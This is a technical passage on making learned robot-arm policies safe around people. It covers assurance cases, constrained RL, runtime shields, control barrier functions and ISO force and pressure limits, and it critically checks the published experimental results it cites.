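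The failure rates support him. If a policy strikes too hard once in 1,000 handovers and makes 100 handovers an hour, it fails dangerously 0.1 times an hour, which is 100,000 times the upper limit for PL d. It would be hard to prove that even a much better policy meets the limit, because the necessary test would run to millions of hours. For conventional controls, engineers can calculate the rate from the known reliability of the parts and follow established rules for the software. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, so a manufacturer cannot claim PL d for a neural network just by following the standard's software rules.

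However, the international standards bodies do not rule out learned safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the final draft of that report, says that designers often use AI where no scientific model of the underlying behaviour exists. The lack of a model makes AI useful for such tasks but also makes its safety hard to demonstrate. More detailed guidance is in preparation as the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as a guide for professionals who build AI into safety functions.

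The strongest argument for a learned safety function is that simple devices cannot recognise every danger. A force sensor reacts only after the arm has touched the hand, whereas a network that reads camera images might detect that the worker is holding the part with curled fingers and stop the arm earlier. A powered exoskeleton poses a harder problem. A separate component can limit its torque, but a wearer who stumbles may need the right torque at the right moment to stay upright, and no simple limit can supply that.

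Another objection, which Senczyszyn and colleagues raise about safety layers, is that a separate component protects only against dangers its designers foresaw. This objection is weaker when the component limits the physical cause of the injury. A force monitor can detect that the policy is pressing too hard whether the cause is a camera error, a strange glove or a flaw in the reward. The objection does apply to the bear repellent accident, because a system that only prevents collisions with people offers no protection against a leaking can.

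The choice therefore depends on whether a simple device can measure and limit whatever causes the injury. One can for the arm that takes parts, so Bearman's rule is sound there, and a conventional monitor should enforce the force limit while the policy only performs the task. For the exoskeleton, conventional components should limit torque and joint angle, but the wearer's balance may still depend partly on the policy. If so, the manufacturer has to support the safety claim about balance with evidence about the policy, and may have to restrict use to places with a handrail or harness.

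### Write claims that a test could refute

A single measurement can disprove the claim that "the arm never presses on the hand with more than 50 newtons in the stated operating conditions". "The arm handles people gently" is too vague to test, because nobody can say which result would disprove it. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that developers often specify machine learning in terms of optimisation and efficiency instead of what the people affected require.

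The evidence also has to match the claim. Imrie and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal before running out of energy in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal in 60.2 per cent, averaged 15.94 time steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.56 per cent. They judged that the policy met all three requirements.

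The result for unsafe zones does not show this, because the requirement sets a maximum and the team reported an average, which can be below 20 steps even when many missions exceed 20. The success rate is also too close to its threshold to show this, because with 1,000 trials, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about three percentage points in either direction.

A separate verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, and the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed to meet its requirements in this situation and advised revising the training and test plans. Another 500 trials from random starting positions had found no problem. For the part-taking arm, similar targeted tests would start with the gripper already close to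 the hand, or with the camera at its maximum permitted error.

Requirements written in mathematical notation still need a second reader. The paper also states its requirements as formulas that a program checks automatically. As printed, the first formula requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of missions, because the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped. The reported results suggest that this is only a printing error, but in a real project the same mistake could lead a team to certify the wrong behaviour.

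### An assurance case for the part-taking arm

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which a top claim branches into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The table sketches a case for an industrial version of the arm. All numbers except 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second are illustrative, and nobody has gathered this evidence for the Glasgow arm.

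| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** in the stated operating conditions, the arm never applies more than 50 N to a worker's hand | The four claims below | 50 N does not injure a hand at the places the gripper touches |
| **1. Force monitor:** it stops the arm before contact exceeds 50 N, whatever the policy commands, at PL d | Failure-rate calculation; deliberate faults; impacts on an instrumented dummy hand at the highest permitted speed | Nothing beneath the hand; the sensor registers every contact with the arm |
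| **2. Speed limiter:** it keeps the gripper at or below 250 mm/s throughout the handover area, at PL d | Failure-rate calculation; tests with a program that always demands full speed in place of the policy | Workers offer parts only inside the handover area |
| **3. Gripper:** its motor cannot squeeze a finger with more than 50 N | Motor data; measurements between the gripper's fingers | Maintenance staff do not fit a stronger motor |
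| **4. Policy:** it completes at least 99% of handovers without triggering the force monitor | Trials on the real arm with different workers, gloves and camera errors | The people in the trials resemble the workforce |

The first two claims depend on each other because the arm takes time to stop after the monitor reacts, and the force keeps rising in the meantime. If the force measured in the dummy-hand tests exceeds 50 newtons at 250 millimetres per second, the designers have to set a lower speed limit. Claim 3 is necessary because a sensor in the arm's wrist may not detect a finger caught between the two halves of the gripper.

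The first three claims do not rely on the policy. The case includes the fourth because a monitor that stops the arm every few minutes annoys people, and someone may eventually bypass it. The monitor is more likely to stay switched on if the policy rarely triggers it. DGUV reports that ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions.

The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the evidence. If a worker rests a hand on a bench, impact tests on a free-moving dummy hand no longer support claim 1, however well the monitor works. The manufacturer should check each assumption, for example by inspecting the workplace before installation and watching how workers hold out the parts.

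### AMLAS and SAFE-RL

Two published frameworks can help a team build such a case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process developed at the University of York. The stages cover the safety scope, the requirements for the learned component, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces evidence and part of the argument. The paperwork is substantial, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 safety evidence artefacts.

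AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples, so its data stage produces datasets. An RL policy generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL, an adaptation by Imrie and colleagues, replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. It treats the simulator as a source of data and requires it to reproduce real physics accurately and cover the operating conditions. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

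SAFE-RL, a framework by Dearstyne and colleagues, was written for RL from the start. It groups its 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. The framework uses questions instead of claims because a team that sets out to support a claim may overlook evidence against it. Developers can choose their evidence from predefined options or describe it in their own words.

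The published answers depend heavily on who gave them. One question was whether the system can detect situations outside its training. A drone specialist described a statistical measure of how far each new observation lies from the training data. Another wrote, "I don't have a complete answer for this", then assumed that the drone had some kind of anomaly detection. Both answers have a tick in the table of responses.

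AMLAS-RL is the better basis for an assurance case, because it traces each safety requirement to a test and assigns the final tests to a separate team. SAFE-RL is quicker to use and more explicit about people. Its questions cover whether someone can take control, what the overseer can see and whether enough information survives to investigate a failure. A team could answer these questions before training, turn the answers into requirements and test them using AMLAS-RL. The team would still have to add questions about contact force, since the examples in both papers are drones and vehicles that are supposed to avoid touching anything.

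## Keep the learned policy from hitting people

The arm that takes parts from a worker's hand has to touch the palm, but it should not touch anyone on the way there or back. A worker may lean over the bench or reach for a dropped screw while the arm is moving, and the policy may respond badly to a posture that was absent from its training. Designers can penalize collisions in the reward, train the policy to keep expected collisions below a limit, or add a safety layer. Only the safety layer can rule out a collision, and only while its assumptions about the person and the robot hold.

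### A penalty in the reward

A policy that maximises reward will risk a collision whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a penalty of 100 points. If a short cut past a worker's shoulder saves two points' worth of time and ends in a collision once in 100 trips, the penalty averages one point per trip, so the policy gains by taking the short cut. A penalty of 1,000 points would turn that gain into a loss, but the policy would still gain from a short cut that saves the same time and hits someone once in 1,000 trips.

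The part-taking arm's reward has the same flaw. A 200-newton blow still earns 200 points, and a blow scores worse than no contact only above 300 newtons.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses a small problem to show that adjusting the penalty may not help. The goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos x, the task error, is as small as possible while sin x, the harm, stays at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. With a penalty, the designer instead minimises cos x + c sin x. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, where the harm is at its maximum, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, where there is no harm but the task error is at its maximum. No value of c gives π/6. A robot with a reward of this shape would either be dangerous or fail at its task, and the developer cannot tell in advance whether a real problem has this shape.

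### A limit on expected cost

Constrained RL keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately. At each step the robot receives a reward and also a cost, a number that is never negative, such as 1 whenever the gripper is within ten centimetres of someone's head. The usual formulation, called a constrained Markov decision process, is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward of an attempt under policy π, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. Many algorithms solve this with a Lagrangian, which is a penalty whose weight λ changes during training:

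max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The designer sets the acceptable level of harm, d, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight, λ, that produces it. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost falls below d.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally hit someone hard. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. Suppose the cost of a handover is the number of newtons by which the force exceeds 50, and the average cost must not exceed 2. A policy that stays below 50 newtons in 99 handovers and strikes a hand with 200 newtons in the hundredth meets this limit, with an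 average cost of 1.5.

A budget of zero closes this gap only in theory. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if harm practically never occurs, but the algorithm estimates that average from a finite number of simulated attempts, which may not include a collision that happens once in 100,000 attempts. Tetteh and Fleming add that with neural networks, the Lagrangian does not guarantee that even the average stays within the budget.

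Their measurements support this. They ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. In the worst 10 per cent of episodes, the mean cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one of the nine results they report had a mean cost across all episodes within the budget. That policy's cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in its worst 10 per cent of episodes, and it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best policy on the same task.

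Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some that target the worst episodes directly. In navigation among many hazards, the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. In simulated walking and running with a speed limit, some policies kept even their worst episodes within budget and still earned a high reward. The researchers suggest that controlling the worst episodes works when many episodes are both safe and successful. An arm that works around someone's hands is probably closer to the navigation tasks, because it has to work close to the hands it must avoid.

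Constrained RL is still worth using, because a policy that seldom goes near people will trigger the safety layer less often. But *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit over a whole attempt does not make each action safe. The safety layer therefore still has to check actions while the robot runs.

### Keep enough distance to stop

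For robots that should not touch anyone, ISO 10218 describes speed and separation monitoring, which means keeping enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can touch it. The simplest version is a light curtain around the arm that stops it when someone steps through. A finer version lets the robot move faster the further away the person is. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the classical formula, which can be written as

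v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(D − C)) − aT − v_h

D is the present distance between the robot and the person. Parma's team set the smallest allowed distance C to 25 centimetres, the person's approach speed v_h to 1.6 metres per second, the robot's reaction time T to 0.15 seconds and its braking deceleration a to 2.5 metres per second squared. With these values, the robot may approach a person at up to 1.4 metres per second from two metres away and up to 0.56 metres per second from one metre away. At 49 centimetres, it has to stand still.

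The formula treats the robot and the person as two points on a line. Real robot arms have several links, people have two hands and a head, and a learned policy may choose a new direction at any moment. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) addresses this with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position a person or robot could reach within a given time.

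### The shield step by step

Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint robot arm on a table where a person was working. Their policy receives the arm's joint angles and speeds, the goal, and the positions of the gripper and of the person's wrists and head. The shield sits between the policy and the motors.

1. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy proposes a target angle for each joint.
2. A planner calculates a smooth motion to that target, the intended motion.
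3. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a full stop to the end of it. The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so it does not swerve.
4. The shield calculates all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. It encloses each body part and each robot link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.
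5. If no robot capsule meets a human capsule at any time before the arm is at rest, the arm carries out the next piece of the intended motion. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed the check.

The shield makes 50 checks for each proposal from the policy, and each check takes half a millisecond on average. If the person moves away while the arm is braking, a later check succeeds and the arm picks up speed again. The arm may therefore only slow down briefly where a light curtain would have stopped it.

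The proof that this works is by induction. The arm starts at rest, and the researchers count a stationary arm as safe. If the arm has a verified stop available at some check, the shield tests a further piece of motion with a new stop at its end. If the test succeeds, the arm makes that movement and has the new stop available afterwards; otherwise, it follows the old stop. Either way, the arm moves safely until the next check and still has a verified stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later check.

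The old stop remains valid however the person has moved since the shield verified it, because the human capsules used in that check covered every place the person could reach before the arm came to rest.

The proof holds for any policy, including the random one at the start of training. Engineers can therefore leave the shield on during training, and nobody has to interpret the network's parameters to support the claim.

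### How far a hand travels while the arm brakes

The distance that the shield needs depends mainly on how quickly the arm can stop. In the paper, a joint turns at no more than v = 2 radians per second. During a stop, it decelerates at up to a = 10 radians per second squared, and this deceleration can change by at most j = 400 radians per second cubed, the jerk limit. The brakes therefore need a/j = 0.025 seconds to reach full strength. For any joint speed above a²/j, here 0.25 radians per second, the time to stop is

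v/a + a/j = 2/10 + 10/400 = 0.225 seconds

In that time, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 45 centimetres. The 4 milliseconds of intended motion before the stop add almost another centimetre. The same calculation for other speeds and limits gives the following distances.

| Joint speed | Braking limits | Time to stop | Distance a hand travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 10 rad/s², 400 rad/s³ | 0.225 s | 45 cm |
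| 1 rad/s | 10 rad/s², 400 rad/s³ | 0.125 s | 25 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s², 400 rad/s³ | 0.075 s | 15 cm |
| 2 rad/s | 2 rad/s², 15 rad/s³ | 1.13 s | 2.27 m |

The last row uses the gentler limits that the planner applies to ordinary motion to spare the joints. If the arm also stopped that gently, it could hardly move at full speed with anyone in the room, so the shield brakes as hard as the manufacturer permits. The arm also moves while it brakes. A joint at full speed turns another 0.225 radians, so a gripper 80 centimetres from that joint travels another 18 centimetres. If the hand and the gripper are heading straight for each other, they need a gap of about 64 centimetres, plus any error in the measured position of the hand.

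### What happened in simulation

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without, and gave the arm a random goal in every episode. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and using a wrench, with slight variations in position and starting time. Critical collisions, in which the moving arm hits the person, occurred in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies reached the goal in about 65 per cent of episodes.

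In about 10 per cent of the shielded policy's episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. In another 25 per cent, the arm reached its time limit of 100 actions, or about 20 seconds. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that in most of them the person was blocking the way to the goal.

The reward may have put the unshielded policy at a disadvantage. The policy received −1 for each action that did not reach the goal, and a collision ended the episode, so a crash after ten actions scored −10 while running out of time scored −100. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions and let the policy act up to 250 times a second, but neither change improved training.

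In a separate experiment, they placed the start and the goal so that the shortest path always went through the person, who never blocked the goal itself. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of them in the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy again had no critical collisions and learned to go around the person. The unshielded policy probably failed because a collision ended the episode, so it rarely explored the space beyond the person, whereas the shield stopped the arm and let the episode continue.

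The proof predicts no critical collisions, so observing none mainly shows that the software works as designed. One recording of one person at a table cannot show how often real workers would violate the assumptions behind the proof.

### What the guarantee rests on

The shield needs the position of the person's whole body, to within a stated error. If a crate hides a worker's arm from the camera, the shield has no capsule where the arm is. Old data is also dangerous, because a hand at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the human capsules to allow for a maximum measurement error and delay, but it uses a laboratory motion-tracking system to measure people. If a factory uses cameras and a neural network instead, the network becomes part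 of the safety function.

The top speed that the shields assume for people is also open to question. The 2022 shield assumes 2 metres per second and the 2024 version assumes 1.6, though both papers take their figure from the same edition of ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery. A worker who grabs at a falling part may well move faster. At 3 metres per second, a hand covers 67.5 centimetres while the robot arm brakes from full speed, 50% more than the 2022 shield allows for.

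The 2022 proof also assumes that the motors follow the planned motion exactly. If a worn brake or a heavy load halves the deceleration, the stop takes 0.41 seconds and the hand travels about 83 centimetres. The 2024 version allows a limited deviation from the plan, so the manufacturer has to measure the deviation with the heaviest part the arm will carry, and measure it again as the machine ages.

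Finally, the proof treats a stopped robot as safe. This is reasonable for an arm on a bench, although someone can still walk into a stationary gripper holding a sharp tool. The assumption fails for a robot holding up a patient. The proof also covers only the method, not the equipment that runs it. A computer crash or a loose cable can defeat the shield, so its hardware and software still need a performance level under ISO 13849-1.

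### What stopping costs on real arms

A shield that accounts for every possible movement of a person will often stop the arm for movements that never happen. To measure the loss, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary arm, then simulated how the arm would have moved under different safety rules. A rule that halts the arm whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of its base let it cover only 6.8 per cent of its unshielded path. With the 2022 method it covered 59.2 per cent. On a real Schunk arm beside people who could see it move, the figure was 55.9 per cent, close to the simulated result. Reachable sets recover much of the lost movement, but an arm that is never allowed to touch anyone still loses over 40 per cent of its path at this kind of shared table. The team's newer shield, which permits contact at low energy, loses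 far less.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested the same type of shield on a real Franka arm. The arm's policies were learned from human demonstrations instead of RL, but the shield works the same way for both. In one task, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and the researchers allowed no contact. Without the shield, the arm broke the safety rule in 67 per cent of time steps by moving when the person could have reached it. With the shield, it never broke the rule in 30 trials. The success rate was 77 per cent without the shield and 80 per cent with it, a difference of one trial.

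Two design choices probably helped preserve the success rate. The policy proposes 16 actions at a time, and the shield joins the ones the arm will use into one continuous motion, so the arm does not have to plan a stop after each one. The policy also receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still look like those in the demonstrations when the shield slows the arm.

### Control barrier functions

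A control barrier function expresses safety as a number. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The controller may then use an action u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just γh with a constant γ. For a robot whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, control engineers write the condition as

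L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

The first term is how fast h changes without any action, and the second is how much the action adds to that rate. For example, let h be the distance to a person minus 25 centimetres, and let γ be 2 per second. The distance may then shrink by up to 1 metre per second when h is 50 centimetres, by up to 20 centimetres per second when h is 10 centimetres, and not at all when h is zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and always has an action that meets the condition, h never becomes negative. The safety layer picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. It can slow the arm or steer it around the person, whereas the shield of Thumm and Althoff can only brake.

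The difficulty is ensuring that a permitted action always exists. The current distance between the arm and the person is a poor choice for h, because an arm at full speed cannot stop instantly. Parma and colleagues therefore set h to the smallest distance that would separate them if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus 25 centimetres. To predict that distance, they assume that the person's current acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped.

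In a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, a UR10e arm repeated a pick-and-place path. Under the classical speed formula, it completed 41 laps. With the barrier function and freedom to leave its path, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63 per cent of the points it should have. With a third controller, which required the arm to stay within a narrow tube around the path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of the points.

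Part of this gain comes from a more optimistic assumption about the person. The classical formula always allows for an approach at 1.6 metres per second, whereas the barrier function assumes that someone who is standing still will not suddenly lunge. In a test with a real person, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards them, because the person approached faster than predicted and the motors could not reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to correct this. They conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but their measurements show that this holds only as long as the prediction is right. The shield's assumption is easier to defend because it covers any movement below a stated speed.

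The barrier function also requires the controller to solve a small optimisation problem every 2 milliseconds. The solver missed this deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and each time the arm repeated its previous command. One repeated command is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a manufacturer that claims a performance level has to show what happens if several occur in a row. Another problem, noted by Zhang and colleagues, is that a single barrier function often stops being valid when a robot passes from free motion into contact, because its equations of motion change abruptly.

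Parma's arm followed a fixed path, so the experiment does not show how such corrections affect a learned policy. Römer's team tested a learned policy with a simpler barrier function in the block-sorting task. The policy succeeded in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent under the shield, because the barrier function often pushed the arm sideways into positions that were absent from the demonstrations, and the policy could not recover. A shield that brakes along the intended path is therefore the safer choice for an already trained policy. An RL policy might work better with a barrier function if it trained with the function switched on, because training would include thousands of those sideways pushes before the robot worked near anyone.

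## Limit the force when contact is intended

A robot arm that takes parts from a worker's palm has to touch the hand, so its designers cannot rely on distance to keep the worker safe. They can instead use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps the force, pressure or energy below the level that causes pain or injury. That level depends on the part of the body, the shape of the object touching it and whether the person can move away.

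### Clamped and free contact

If the arm pushes a hand held out in the air, the hand gives way and the push ends quickly, but if the hand is lying on a bench, the arm clamps it and the force lasts until the arm backs off. The standard calls a free push transient contact and clamping quasi-static contact, as IBF Solutions explains. Because clamping begins with an impact, Thumm and colleagues divide it into a possible peak in the first 0.5 seconds and then sustained pressure, which has to stay below the threshold of pain.

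DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists limits for 29 points on the body, which the specification ISO/TS 15066 adopted. ISO 10218 has since absorbed that specification. The table shows some of the limits, along with the stiffness of the spring that represents each body part in measurements.

| Body region | Pressure, clamped (N/cm²) | Force, clamped (N) | Force, brief impact (N) | Spring (N/mm) |
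|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110 to 130 | 130 | no higher limit | 150 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no higher limit | 75 |
| Chest | 120 to 170 | 140 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 |
| Hands and fingers | 190 to 300 | 140 | 280 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 to 250 | 220 | 440 | 50 |

The pressure limits also double for a brief impact, except on the head. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 gives the contact limits in Annex M, which is informative, meaning it offers guidance. Manufacturers should take their figures from that edition.

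The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a small plunger against 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four participants felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact tests that let researchers check the estimated values against measurements, and says that the standards committees will consider the results in the next revision.

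The 50-newton limit for the part-taking arm is well below the 140 newtons allowed for a clamped hand, but it does not account for pressure. If the gripper pushes a screw into the palm and the screw's tip has an area of one square millimetre, it reaches the palm's pressure limit of 260 newtons per square centimetre at only 2.6 newtons, or 5.2 newtons in a brief impact. DGUV notes that when a robot clamps a hand or lower arm, the pressure at the edges of tools and workpieces usually determines whether the design is acceptable.

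### Speed, mass and stiffness

To estimate the force of an impact before building the robot, engineers can treat the body part as a spring. The moving robot has kinetic energy T, and the spring has stiffness K. If the hand is clamped, all this energy compresses the spring, and the peak force is

F = √(2KT)

A free hand moves away and takes some of the energy with it. If the robot's effective mass is m_R, the hand's effective mass is m_H and the robot's speed is v, the peak force is

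F = v √(Kμ), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

For a clamped hand, μ equals m_R. The next table uses a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the standard's effective hand mass of 0.6 kilograms, and a robot moving at the standard's reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second.

| Effective mass of the robot | Force on a free hand | Force on a clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | 41 N | 66 N |
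| 4.26 kg | 50 N | 141 N |
| 20 kg | 52 N | 306 N |

Increasing a robot's mass barely increases the impact force on a free hand, because the hand's own small mass limits it. For a clamped hand, the force grows with the square root of the robot's mass, and at 20 kilograms it exceeds the 280 newtons allowed for a brief impact. This supports one of Thumm and colleagues' criticisms of the standard, whose final draft counts any contact in reduced-speed mode as safe. They point out that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed, and that even a light one can injure someone with a sharp edge.

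They also criticise the standard's basic method of estimating the robot's mass, which takes half the robot's total mass. Earlier research that they cite found this incorrect and recommended the reflected mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The reflected mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the push. If the true value is twice the estimate, the force on a clamped hand is 41 per cent higher than the designer calculated.

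### How SARA shield chooses a limit

A robot that always assumes it might clamp someone has to move slowly whenever a person is within reach. SARA shield, the newer of the two shields from Thumm's group, works out whether clamping is possible and applies the stricter limit only then. It relies on verified stops like the earlier shield, but its check has more steps:

1. The shield checks whether the reachable sets of the robot and the person meet. If they do not, the motion may go ahead at any speed.
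2. If they do meet, the shield looks for a way to clamp the person, either between the robot and a fixed object, such as a table, or between two links of the robot.
3. It then rules out clamping where the gap is too wide for the body part to get stuck, where every point of the link is moving away from the object, or where the robot's joints are built so that two links cannot pinch anything.
4. It compares the kinetic energy of the link with the limit for that type of contact, body part and robot shape.

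The shield has to check every point of a link because the near end of a long link can swing away from a table while the far end comes down on a hand. If one hand could lie on top of another, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lower of their energy limits.

These are the limits for a hand, in joules. Half a joule is roughly the energy of a one-kilogram weight after falling five centimetres.

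| Shape that touches the hand | Clamped | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

A gripper with a sharp edge and an effective mass of 0.93 kilograms could approach a free hand at 0.90 metres per second, but a hand on a bench at only 0.21.

Oddly, a wedge may hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt object. The blunt limits come from the standard, while those for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage, and Thumm's team assumes that human skin resembles the skin of animal dew claws. A wedge at 2 joules might leave the skin intact and still hurt a great deal. A manufacturer that wants to prevent pain should cap the energy for every shape at the blunt limit or lower.

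### What the SARA experiments measured

Thumm and colleagues compared SARA shield with other safety rules in the simulation described earlier, which used recordings of people at work. The figures below are percentages of the distance the arm would have covered without a shield.

| Safety rule | Blunt gripper | Sharp gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Always at or below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| No contact while moving (2022 method) | 59.2% | 59.2% |
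| At or below 0.25 m/s only when someone is near | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, always assuming clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

On a real Schunk arm with an edged gripper, SARA shield achieved 93.7 per cent. Allowing gentle contact therefore recovers most of the movement that an arm loses when it must never touch anyone. The paper attributes the last ten percentage points to distinguishing free contact from clamping. This makes sense for sharp grippers but not for blunt ones, because the published limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases. The paper does not explain the difference.

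To test clamping, the team drove the arm into a certified force-measuring device with four gripper shapes and settings for five body parts, repeating each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers told the software where the body part was and made sure it detected clamping, so these tests checked the energy limits but not the classification.

To test free contact, the team had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. The pendulum's energy stayed below the limit at every mass and speed, but this does not prove that the robot's own energy did, because the pendulum may absorb only part of it. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum (1.13 kilograms) would absorb only about two-thirds of the energy of an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms.

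SARA shield limits the initial impact and leaves sustained pressure to a separate system. In the experiments, a force sensor on the gripper triggered a reaction within a tenth of a second. The energy check also assumes that people do not move into contact that would hurt them. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms that swings into a stationary gripper at 1.6 metres per second has 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, more than the limit for blunt contact. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path in these tests, but the check does not depend on how the motion was chosen, so it would work the same way with an RL policy.

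### How ContactRL learned a light touch

SARA shield limits the damage a policy can do, while *ContactRL* tries to make the policy itself gentle. Mulkana and colleagues trained it with five versions of the reward, each with different weights for reaching the hand, contact force, smoothness and step size. They tested the resulting policies in 1,000 simulated attempts, without a safety layer.

With the reaching term alone, 52 per cent of attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13 per cent with no loss of speed, but doubling that weight made the arm overly cautious. Adding the smoothness term made the arm's speed more even, though it still approached the hand too abruptly. The final version added the step-size term, and 0.2 per cent of its attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Three weights changed between the 13 per cent version and the final one, so the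 force term alone does not explain the whole reduction. The printed formula gives the smoothness term a positive weight, which would reward jerky movement, but the text describes a penalty, so this is probably a printing error.

The simulator uses the contact force to calculate the reward, but the nine inputs listed for the policy do not include a force reading. The policy can therefore only learn to approach in a way that usually produces light contact.

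*ContactRL* compares its result with those of two constrained RL methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each training update to keep the expected cost near its limit. SAC-Lagrangian adds the adjustable penalty described earlier to the algorithm that *ContactRL* uses.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Average time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
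| Average force | 9.90 N | 6.09 N | 14.77 N |
| Standard deviation of force | 14.70 N | 44.02 N | 29.55 N |
| Reported violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

*ContactRL* succeeded far more often than CPO or SAC-Lagrangian, but its violation rate was no lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations. The paper does not report the cost limits used for these two constrained methods, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

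Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 87.7 per cent, but the results give 87.17. The paper reports a violation rate of 0.2 per cent for *ContactRL*, but its count of one violation in 1,000 attempts gives 0.1 per cent. It reports 2.41 per cent for CPO, but its count of seven gives 0.7 per cent. No single number of attempts would make both reported rates correct. These discrepancies do not change the ranking on success, but the violation rates are too uncertain to use in a safety claim.

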